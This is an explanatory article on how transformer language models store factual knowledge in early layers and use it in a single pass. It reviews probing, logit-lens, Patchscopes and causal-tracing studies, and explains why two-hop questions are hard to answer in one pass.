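# Reuse of knowledge stored in the early layers of transformer language models

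## How a transformer stores a fact and uses it in one pass

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a good one produces "Seattle" without using a database. The link between the tower and the city is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. GPT-3 has 96 layers. To produce one more word, the model runs every layer once, from bottom to top.

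Several lines of research suggest that transformers store much of their factual knowledge in their early layers. If so, questions that need two facts in sequence can be hard to answer in one pass. The model may retrieve the first fact only after the layer that stores the second has run, and a standard transformer runs each layer only once per pass.

### The parts of a layer

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a vector of *d* numbers. (In the largest version of GPT-2 the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and *d* is 1,600.) From then on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer changes that vector by adding to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at one position as

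h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where h_l is the hidden state after layer *l*, a_l is the output of the layer's attention sublayer and m_l is the output of its MLP sublayer. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron. Many papers call the same part the feed-forward layer.) The attention sublayer computes a_l from the previous layer's hidden states at this position and at all earlier positions, never later ones. The MLP sublayer then computes m_l from the sum h_(l−1) + a_l, at this position alone. Both sublayers rescale their input first, a step the formula leaves out.

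Chaining the update from the bottom of the stack gives the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use in their survey of the field:

h_l = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_l + m_l)

The hidden state at any depth is therefore the token's embedding plus everything the sublayers below have added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

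Attention moves information between positions. Each attention sublayer has several heads working in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can draw on, and the match between query and key determines each position's weight. The head then adds up the weighted value vectors from those positions and writes the result into the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress that which positions a head draws on is separable from what it copies from them. In the Space Needle sentence, a head at the final "of" might draw on "Needle" and copy only information about location.

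### The MLP sublayer as a memory

The MLP sublayer also has keys and values, though they have nothing to do with the ones in attention. The account that uses these words is by now history. It goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, a preprint that became a conference paper in 2021. Leaving out constant terms, they write the sublayer as

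FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the input vector, K and V are weight matrices with the same number of rows, and f is a simple non-linear function, typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying x by a row of K gives a number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. Applying f to that number gives the row's memory coefficient. The sublayer's output is the sum of the rows of V, each multiplied by the coefficient of the matching row of K. So a row of K acts as a pattern detector, and the matching row of V is what the sublayer adds to the residual stream when the pattern is present. In the idealised picture of a stored fact, a key responds to "the performer of Imagine" and its value pushes the hidden state towards "John Lennon".

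Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. They sampled ten keys from each layer, collected the 25 sentence beginnings that produced the highest coefficients for each key, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word ("substitutes" for one key in the first layer). In layers 10 to 16, they more often involved meaning, such as a shared topic like television shows.

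The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each one into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and checked whether its top token was the word that came next in the key's strongest example. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but thousands of times higher than chance. In at least 68% of cases, a layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its memories, so a single memory usually did not determine the layer's prediction. These results support the view that the MLP stores associations, but not the view that facts are stored in the early layers. If anything, the more meaningful patterns were in the later layers, and most of the associations were regularities in wording rather than facts about named things.

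Meng and colleagues use a looser version of the idea. They treat the MLP's second matrix, W, as a linear associative memory, meaning that W · k ≈ v holds for many pairs of vectors (k, v) at once. In this view, a key k is a pattern of activity across all the neurons in the sublayer, typically one that represents a subject such as the Space Needle, and no fact has its own row. Editing W could still change a fact, but it would also change weights that other facts use.

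Researchers still use the key-value reading, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which puts the constant terms back into the formula. The sublayer is different in newer models. Barez and colleagues note that Llama 3 has a gated variant and DeepSeek-V3 has a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs. In both designs, the sublayer's output is still added to the residual stream.

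*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives a rival account, in which the subject's own vector holds the facts. A person's vector combines their attributes (birthplace, occupation, language and so on), and the MLP acts as a general-purpose selector for whichever attribute the question names. The same MLP weights could therefore work for an entirely new set of people. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that in real models this vector might form some layers above the embedding rather than in the embedding itself, particularly for names that span several tokens.

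### One question through the stack

The standard example of a two-hop question, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024). A model that answers in two steps needs two facts, written as the triplets (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Imagine is the source entity, Yoko Ono is the target entity, and John Lennon, whom the prompt never names, is the bridge entity. The two most important positions are the last token of "Imagine" and the final "is", where the model makes its prediction.

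Suppose an invented 32-layer model stores the performer fact in the MLP of layer 10. In the first nine layers, attention copies the word "performer" forward to the position of "Imagine", which is possible because "performer" comes earlier in the sentence. At layer 10, the hidden state at that position matches the key for "performer of Imagine", and the MLP adds a vector for John Lennon. Over the next few layers, attention carries that vector to the position of "is", where information about "spouse" has also arrived. A later MLP, say in layer 18, must then respond to the combination of John Lennon and spouse by adding a vector for Yoko Ono. If layer 18 stores that association, the model answers correctly.

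Suppose instead that the spouse fact is stored only in layer 6. John Lennon appears at the position of "Imagine" only after layer 10, so layer 6 has already processed that position without Lennon in its input. Layer 6 can't access Lennon from later positions either. At "is" and every token after it, the layer's attention sublayer draws on earlier positions as they stood after layer 5. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) described early on how this limits each layer to what lower layers have computed about the past, even when higher layers have already computed something better.

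Information from later layers can get back to earlier ones by one route, the output token, which joins the input and enters at the bottom of the stack. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) point out in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that this route is narrow, since one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. That can still be enough for a name. If the model first writes out "John Lennon", layer 6 receives Lennon as ordinary input and can retrieve the spouse fact. The same happens when a user directly enters "The spouse of John Lennon is". A model can therefore answer each half of the question correctly when asked separately but fail on the full question.

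The trouble comes from order, and depth as such has little to do with it. A fact in layer 20 is just as unreachable if the bridge entity appears at layer 22, and a fact in layer 6 causes no difficulty if the bridge entity has appeared by layer 4. (Nor does a correct answer prove that two lookups took place. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" occur together in plenty of text, and a model might link them directly.)

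### Three ways a fact can serve later computation

A model can "reuse" early knowledge in different senses. In the weakest sense, later layers read what early layers have added to the residual stream, which every transformer does. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel between layers, in which information persists unless some layer removes it. Many neurons share this channel. By their count, the layers below the midpoint of a 50-layer model contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Later layers also receive the earlier contributions mixed together. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the example of layer 30, which cannot pick out what layer 3 wrote and can only use whatever has survived the additions in between.

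For the Imagine question, reading early outputs doesn't help with the second hop, because layer 6 never wrote anything about Lennon's wife. It would help only if the model had prepared the answer in advance. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that such a model is possible. The source entity's vector can hold the answers to every chain of relations that starts from that entity, and the layers then narrow them down. But with R relations and k hops, the vector needs room for on the order of R^k answers, so 17 relations and two hops already require room for 289 answers per entity.

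In the stronger sense, reuse means applying the early weights again. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) represents a store of facts as a function f that takes an entity and a relation and returns another entity. The Imagine question is then f(f(Imagine, performer), spouse), which uses the same store twice. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) describes the same process as two key-value lookups. The first returns the bridge entity as its value, and that entity and the next relation together form the key for the second. A standard transformer cannot use the same store twice in a single pass. Looped models can, because they send their hidden states through the same layers more than once. Researchers can force this reuse in an ordinary model by back-patching, or copying a hidden state from a later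 layer into an earlier one on a second run.

A standard transformer can keep a second copy of the fact in a later layer. Johnston and colleagues write this duplicate storage as f₂(f₁(Imagine, performer), spouse), where f₁ and f₂ hold the same facts in different layers. They give formulas for the storage required. With 1,000 people and 17 relations, each of which links every person to some other person at random, storing all the facts once takes about 169,000 bits, and storing them twice takes about 339,000. A model that skipped the lookups and memorised the answer to every two-hop question separately would need about 2.9 million bits.

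Someone who can see only a model's answers can still tell these arrangements apart, at least in principle, by asking two-hop questions that were absent from training. A model that has memorised its answers will fail all of them. With two copies, the model should succeed if training included the first fact as the first step of some other question and the second fact as the second step of one, because each copy learns only from its own kind of use. With one store that runs twice, it is enough for each fact to have appeared in training at all, even on its own. (These are predictions. They assume that the model has perfectly learned how to combine the lookups, which is a lot to assume.)

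### Four claims that need separate evidence

The argument that models fail because they cannot go back to early knowledge rests on four claims:

1. Facts become readable in the hidden states of early layers.
2. The weights of those layers are causally needed for the answer.
3. Later layers lack some of the facts that early layers hold.
4. Running the early weights again, on the new intermediate result, recovers those facts.

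It's easy to slide from one to the next, and the methods differ in which claim they bear on.

Two tools mainly help test the first claim. The logit lens multiplies a hidden state from partway up the stack by the unembedding matrix, as though the model ended there, and shows which tokens score highest. It can miss information that is present, since early hidden states may not be in a format that the unembedding matrix can decode. Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues introduced in 2024, inserts the hidden state into a different prompt and lets the model continue that prompt in words. As Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, the layers that run after the insertion can add information that the hidden state didn't contain. A hidden state that encodes only "John Lennon" might well produce a sentence that mentions Yoko Ono. Even a perfect reading would leave the second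 claim open, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

Testing the second claim requires intervening on the model. Causal tracing, developed by Meng and colleagues, runs a prompt normally and then again with noise added to the subject's embeddings. It then repeats the noisy run with one hidden state restored from the normal run and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. But a hidden state depends on every layer below it, so a strong recovery at layer 15 does not by itself show that the fact is stored in layer 15's weights. Early layers may also be necessary because they combine the tokens of a name or identify "Imagine" as a song rather than a verb in this prompt. A model without that step would fail wherever its facts were stored.

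The third claim is the hardest to establish because it is about an absence. When a model fails the Imagine question, layer 18 may have no record of Lennon's marriage, or it may have one whose key does not match the vector that arrives. The model's answer alone cannot distinguish these cases. On the account that puts facts in the subject's vector, another possibility is that the selector in the later layers works, but the vector for John Lennon that reaches it carries his name without his attributes.

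Rerunning the early layers can give misleading evidence for or against the fourth claim. These layers were trained on hidden states typical of their own depth, so a hidden state from layer 20 may not work as a key even when they store the required fact. A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing. A successful rerun gives the model more steps of computation as well as a second use of the early weights, and the extra steps alone might explain the improvement. One way to separate the two effects is to rerun the same number of later layers instead and check whether the model still produces the answer.

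## What can be read from the hidden states at each depth

The first of the four claims, that facts become readable in the hidden states of early layers, is the easiest to test. Researchers usually test it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states while the model is left unchanged.

### Training and scoring a probe

To find the layer at which a landmark's country becomes readable, a researcher can run a few hundred landmark names through the model and record the hidden state h at the last token of each name after every layer. For each layer separately, the researcher then fits a matrix A and a vector b so that softmax(A · h + b) gives a high probability to the right country. Testing each fit on new landmarks gives one score per layer, and these scores form a curve over depth. *LUMOS* (2026) chooses the best layer on one set of questions and reports its score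 on another, which is a useful precaution because, with 80 layers to choose from, one will look good by luck.

A score means little without a baseline. If 40% of the landmarks are in the United States, a classifier that ignores the hidden state and always outputs "United States" is right 40% of the time. Only the margin above this majority baseline can count as evidence of what the hidden state contains.

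A probe can beat that baseline and still reveal little about the model, because the probe may have learned the task itself. The hidden state at "Needle" identifies the word "Needle", and a flexible enough probe can memorise which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model that predates the spread of transformers, for parts of speech, using a set of 45 tags. For their control task, they gave each word a random tag from that set and kept it wherever the word occurred. ELMo has no information about the random tags, so any success on the control task comes from the probe's memorisation. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

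A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 neurons reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

The correction can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but much less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily in the first layer, because it is closer to the input, and can rely on word identity to make its predictions. This matters for any claim that early layers hold facts, because names are easiest to recognise in those layers.

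*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as a poor imitation of language, because the ideal solver is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. For facts, a simpler safeguard is to put each subject in either the training set or the test set, never both, so that the probe can't have memorised the test subjects' labels. It can still learn that names ending in "-sson" tend to be Scandinavian. Keeping the probe simple helps too. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), a test with decoy answers cut the accuracy of a small neural-network probe to 0.541, close to chance, while a linear probe still scored 0.724.

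### Why different tools date the same fact differently

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, applied linear probes and the logit lens to Llama models on prompts like "The atomic number of Mg is". The probes could recover atomic numbers well from the intermediate layers, but the token "12" entered the logit lens's top 50 candidates only in much later layers.

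The logit lens and a probe can give different results and both be right. The logit lens detects a fact only once the hidden state points towards the output token, whereas a probe learns its own directions for one attribute and can find a fact in any linear format. The tuned lens falls between the two. *MicroLens* (2026) describes it as learning a separate correction for each layer, which is applied before the unembedding matrix.

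Patchscopes can usually read information at earlier layers than other methods, because it uses the rest of the model to decode the hidden state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared it with logistic-regression probes on 12 kinds of fact and common-sense knowledge in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Averaged over layers, Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six of the 12, and its advantage was most consistent in early layers. For companies' chief executives, its accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 5.0% for the probe.

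That comparison favours Patchscopes in two ways. The probe could only choose among answers from its training set, and few companies share a chief executive, so the right answer was probably often missing. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also counted a Patchscopes reading as correct if any choice of insertion layer produced the answer within 20 tokens. A correct reading from an early layer may therefore mean only that the hidden state identifies the company.

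Even identifying the subject takes several layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had the model Vicuna 13B describe its own hidden states for "Diana, Princess of Wales". It described a country in the United Kingdom from the states at layers 1 and 2, a royal title from layer 4, and Diana herself only from layer 6. A lookup that depends on the whole name could hardly start much before layer 6.

The layer at which an attribute becomes readable also depends on the token position. A probe at the end of the subject's name may detect the attribute many layers before a lens at the end of the prompt does, because the answer must first reach that position, where the model has to produce it.

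### Attributes of people, companies and buildings

Ravfogel and colleagues ran the largest recent test. They propose that a subject's vector holds its attributes, in which case a linear map should be able to extract each one. They probed five pretrained models (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4) using a dataset of 4,610 entities and 42 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a building's architect. They compiled the dataset with Claude, which they instructed to skip any entity with a doubtful attribute.

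For each relation and layer, a linear map was trained from the subject's hidden state to the unembedding row of the answer's first token. The whole vocabulary was then ranked by closeness to the map's output, for subjects absent from training. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, to which each test subject contributes 1 if the right token comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The table below averages the scores over the five models. Layer 0 is the token embeddings, before any layer has run.

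| Category | Score at layer 0 | Score at best layer | Depth of best layer, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 | 30–100% |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 | 75–100% |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 | 100% |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 | 25–100% |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 | 40–100% |

Ravfogel and colleagues put the best layer at roughly 50–80% of depth, but the individual results vary much more widely. In 11 of the 25 combinations of model and category, the best layer is the last one, and in five it is at 40% of depth or below. Scores change little across the upper layers, so a small difference in score can shift the best layer a long way.

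A second test gave more regular results. It used three of the five models and T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to structured facts. For each model, Ravfogel and colleagues kept only the facts for which the answer's first token was among the model's top three predictions. At the best layer, the probes ranked the right token first for 53–55% of facts, against a majority baseline of 14–18%. The scores started well above zero at layer 0, peaked at about 75% of depth in all three models and dipped slightly at the end. Accuracy varied widely between relations, with about 85% for languages spoken but only 30–40% for place of birth.

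At layer 0, the embeddings alone give almost two thirds of the best layer's score for people. This may reflect cues in the names rather than facts stored in the embeddings. "Giovanni" suggests a man, Italy and the Italian language, whoever the person is. Consistent with this, gender and country of birth were among the easier relations for Qwen3-14B. Neither a majority baseline nor a random-label control removes such cues, because names really do correlate with these attributes. A probe that sees only the spelling of the name would be a better comparison.

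Embeddings can hold specific facts, at least in a small model. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on about 184,000 sentences made from the same dataset, until it reproduced 99.4% of a sample of them. Probes ranked the right token first 71% of the time using the embeddings, but only 52% using the hidden state after the layer. They attribute the drop to the layer being trained to predict the next word of the sentence at the subject's position, since that word is usually not the answer. So when a fact becomes harder to read at greater depth, the model hasn't necessarily lost it.

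### What a late peak means for early storage

A peak at 75% of depth is weaker evidence against early layers holding the knowledge than it seems. The peak shows where a fact is easiest to read, which can be long after the fact first entered the hidden state. The hidden state is a running sum, so something that layer 6 added can still be present after layer 24, and later layers may have made it easier to read.

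On T-REx, the probe's performance keeps rising through the middle layers before it peaks. If the early layers supplied all the facts in a form that a linear map can read, performance should level off early. The middle layers must therefore either add facts or convert them into that form, and the probe does not distinguish between these.

For two-hop questions, the delay is a problem either way. If the second lookup needs a clear vector for the bridge entity, and that vector is ready only three quarters of the way up, the lookup has to happen in the last quarter of the stack, wherever the first fact came from. (A lookup might succeed with a much less clear vector, in which case the peak exaggerates the delay.)

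Probing studies in 2019 reported that BERT, an early transformer, represented syntax in its lower layers and meaning in its higher layers. Later "concept depth" studies made similar comparisons in larger models. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) note that work from 2022 attributed some of these layer effects to artefacts of position and training. This is a reason for caution when interpreting the exact layer where probe performance peaks.

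### Related attributes that overlap and then separate

Lei and Cooper studied what happens to a subject's other attributes when a prompt is about only one of them, using the first 50 elements of the periodic table as subjects. They wrote 11 templates for sentences that end just before the answer ("The atomic number of Mg is") and 11 for questions. They then trained linear regressions on the hidden state at the last token to predict numerical attributes such as atomic number, atomic mass and group (the element's column in the table).

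In the first layer of Llama-3.1-70B, the hidden states clustered by template, so wording mattered more than the element. By layer 50 of 80 they clustered by element, and elements with similar properties lay near each other.

Lei and Cooper then tried to predict an element's group from the hidden states for prompts that asked only about its atomic number. Up to the intermediate layers, this worked about as well as with prompts that asked about the group, but in later layers it worked much less well. The group was also harder to predict in late layers with the question templates, where the next word is often "The", than with the sentence templates.

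Lei and Cooper compared the directions their probes had learned to see whether attributes share space. Two random directions in a space as large as this model's almost always have a cosine similarity between −0.036 and 0.036, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The probes' similarities were high in the earliest layers, which Lei and Cooper attribute to shared wording. They then fell, rose in the intermediate layers and fell again towards the end. Lei and Cooper describe this as a move from superposition, in which related attributes overlap, to separation.

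Some of the overlap comes from chemistry. Atomic mass rises almost in step with atomic number, so probes for the two would learn similar directions in nearly any model. But the labels are the same at every layer, so they can't explain why the similarity rises and falls. The testing procedure is a bigger worry. Lei and Cooper used five-fold cross-validation but do not say whether they kept all the prompts about an element in the same fold. If magnesium appeared in both training and test data under different templates, a probe could score well by memorising its label, which is what a control task is meant to detect.

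If the pattern holds, the middle layers would have a special role in two-hop questions, because there the model would have most of an entity's attributes available at once, before narrowing them down to the one it is about to output.

### Readable information that the model may not use

The main objection to this work is that a probe can extract information that the model never uses. McGovern and colleagues give an example from outside factual knowledge. They used Llama 3 models to rank passages of Latin sermons by how closely their phrasing paralleled a given passage. Probes scored about 0.93 out of 1, whereas the models scored only 0.17 to 0.18 when asked directly. But the probes could have succeeded by using information about position rather than rhetoric, because parallel passages tend to be close together in a sermon. A baseline that used only the distance between passages scored 0.98.

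Lei and Cooper ran one experiment that tested directly whether the model uses this information. They fitted a map between hidden states and points on a three-dimensional spiral, defined by atomic number and group. For each element, they built an artificial hidden state from the element's position on the spiral, without using its real hidden state, and inserted it at layer 20 of 80. The prompt said only "element", so the inserted state was the only indication of which element was meant. In 72% of cases, the model's answer was within 2 of the correct atomic number. When Lei and Cooper shuffled the atomic numbers in a simpler, linear version of the map, the figure was 10%.

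So the later layers can use what is present a quarter of the way up. It is less clear how much of this is knowledge of chemistry, because the spiral also achieved 48% with prompts that were about plain numbers and never mentioned elements. There is also some evidence that models use information at the very bottom. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found that about 15% of the recall paths in Llama and Qwen models needed intact information at layer 0.

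### Facts that models hold but fail to produce

The opposite situation, in which a model has a fact but fails to state it, bears directly on the idea of knowledge that later computation cannot reach. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how common it is. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, then among the strongest. A model counted as having encoded a fact if it could supply the missing name or date after reading the original passage up to that point, or answer a question placed there. It counted as knowing the fact if it could also answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. (One direction asks where Oasis played their first gig, the other which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.)

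The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without writing out their reasoning. Rarity affected recall far more than encoding. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from obscure ones. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular pages and 63.3% of those from obscure ones. When reasoning-trained models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

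Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on one of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. A passage of about 100 words may also help a model guess. The differences between popular and obscure facts are harder to explain this way, because the same definitions apply to both. Calderon and colleagues used only the models' answers, so their results don't link the failures to particular layers. The tests also involved single facts, so a missing second lookup can't generally explain the failures.

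Some results suggest that a probe can find facts in a model's hidden states that the model fails to state. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), linear models trained on hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report larger gains in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They used fifty labelled questions to find the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers, then scored new answers along that direction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, this method scored 38 to 52 percentage points higher than ranking the answers by the model's own probabilities, though the ranking used no labelled examples. A direction found with science questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA,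 so each direction may partly reflect how one benchmark words its right and wrong answers. They also did not test the early layers, only those from about 60% of depth upwards.

Most of the advantage of using hidden states disappears against stronger baselines. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how often a detector ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer. Adding hidden states to a detector that already used the model's output raised this rate on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. The gain was 0.004 or less on a second task, where the baseline was already close to perfect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-1.7B predicted whether an answer was correct 2.4 percentage points better than the best predictor based on the prompt alone,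 but 2.5 points worse on obscure items. Both differences were within the noise.

These findings are compatible with those of Calderon and colleagues. A fact can be in the weights without ever entering the hidden states for a particular question. If the wording fails to trigger the lookup, the model gives a wrong answer, and a probe on that run has nothing extra to find. The same fact may appear when the original passage precedes the question. (The sceptical studies tested whether hidden states reveal that an answer is wrong, which is easier than recovering the right one. They therefore leave open whether the right answer is sometimes present.)

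### From a readable fact to the weights behind it

Probing can support the first claim for a given model, attribute, position and layer if the score beats the right baselines. The evidence so far supports a modest version of that claim. Some attributes are partly readable from the embeddings onwards, though clues in names may explain much of that early signal. Most attributes are easier to read in higher layers.

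A probe can't show which weights store a fact, because different mechanisms can produce the same curve of accuracy across layers. Suppose a probe at "Needle" can first read "Seattle" after layer 12. The MLP in layer 12 may have added the city, or the attention sublayer may have copied it from an earlier position. Layer 5 may also have added the city in a form that a linear map could not read, which layer 12 then converted into one it could.

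Probes also miss stored facts that the model doesn't retrieve while processing the prompt. For example, if a fact about someone's spouse is stored in layer 6 but the bridge entity appears only after layer 10, the model has already passed the layer that holds the fact. Duplicate copies of a fact are just as hard to detect. Once "Seattle" is readable at layer 12, a second copy of the fact in layer 20 may not change the probe's score. Researchers have to disturb the layers to find out which ones an answer depends on.

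## What happens when layers are disturbed or removed

An answer depends on a layer if changing that layer's output changes the answer. Researchers test this by altering hidden states partway through a run or by deleting layers. The results are relevant mainly to the second claim, that the model needs the weights of its early layers to answer.

### Causal tracing, step by step

Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 facts that the model could already complete. It ran each prompt in three ways:

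1. A normal run of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The right next token had an average probability of 27.0%.
2. A noisy run, in which the noise on the subject had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves. The average probability fell to 8.5%.
3. A noisy run with one clean hidden state put back. The layers above then compute as usual from this mixture of clean and noisy states.

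The restored state's indirect effect is the gain in probability from the second run to the third. Measuring it at every layer and position revealed two regions with strong effects. One was at the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was at the last token of the subject ("Needle"), where the effect peaked at layer 15. Restoring that single state recovered nearly half of the lost probability.

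To separate the effects of MLP and attention sublayers, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of only one kind at a time. Restoring a single sublayer's output made almost no difference, so they restored outputs across ten consecutive layers.

| What they restored | Token position | Layer of peak effect | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last of subject | 15 | 8.7 |
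| Ten MLP outputs | Last of subject | around 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of subject | – | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of prompt | around 32 | 8.0 |

The peak is therefore in the early-to-middle layers, well above the first few. A ten-layer window around layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22, from about a quarter to just under half of the way up the model.

In another experiment, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs at that token to their noisy values. Clean states from the lowest layers then no longer helped, while those from higher layers still did. So a clean state at layer 3, for example, may identify the Space Needle well enough for the middle MLPs to retrieve its link to Seattle, but it doesn't yet carry that link in a form the rest of the model can use.

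Meng and colleagues hypothesise that each middle MLP adds some of the subject's properties and that attention in higher layers copies the total to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any one of the middle MLPs could store any given fact, which led them to try editing facts in a single layer. (Whether tracing predicts where such edits work is a separate question.)

The map looked similar in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention in the first layers mattered more in those models. Some individual facts did not fit the pattern. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", which suggests that the answer came from the French title rather than from stored information about her. The role of the MLP may also depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive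 Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but finds that attention matters more than the MLP in models based on Qwen.

### Early enrichment and late extraction

Causal tracing shows which states can rescue an answer. It doesn't show how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed that route in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 single-fact prompts per model. (Geva also led the key-value study described earlier.)

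One experiment blocked attention from the final position to the subject's tokens, nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five at a time in GPT-J. In the middle-to-upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut the probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect at lower layers. The final position therefore receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

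By that time the subject's hidden state has changed a great deal. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's last token, took the 50 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens, and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. This "attributes rate" rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's token embeddings.

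To find the source of these attributes, they set the output of one kind of sublayer to zero for ten consecutive layers and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Removing the early MLPs reduced the rate by about 88%, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

The attributes rate is a loose measure of knowledge. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The early MLPs clearly supply words related to the subject, but a high rate doesn't establish that they supply correct facts about it.

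The last step is to extract the attribute that completes the prompt. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention sublayer wrote an update at the final position whose top token was the model's eventual answer. The MLPs did so in 31.3%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention was doing more than copying the top item from it. Extraction also depended on the enrichment, falling by up to 50% when Geva and colleagues gave the later attention sublayers the subject's state from an early layer.

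Some of the knowledge may be in the attention weights themselves. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights linked the subject's tokens directly to the answer. In GPT-2 XL there were about 150 such heads, mostly between layers 24 and 45. This complicates the third claim, that later layers lack facts which early layers hold. A head of this kind could in principle supply a second fact late in the pass. (The analysis is approximate, since it applied each head's weights to raw token embeddings, whereas the heads normally receive processed states.)

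### Reading early outputs without rerunning early layers

This is good evidence for reuse in the weak sense. Later attention sublayers use what early MLPs have written, and the answer gets worse without it.

The knockout experiment doesn't test whether the early weights can be reused. Every prompt needed only one fact, and the early layers processed the subject once, in their normal place. A knockout only removes computation, so it can't show whether those layers would produce Yoko Ono if they received John Lennon later in the pass.

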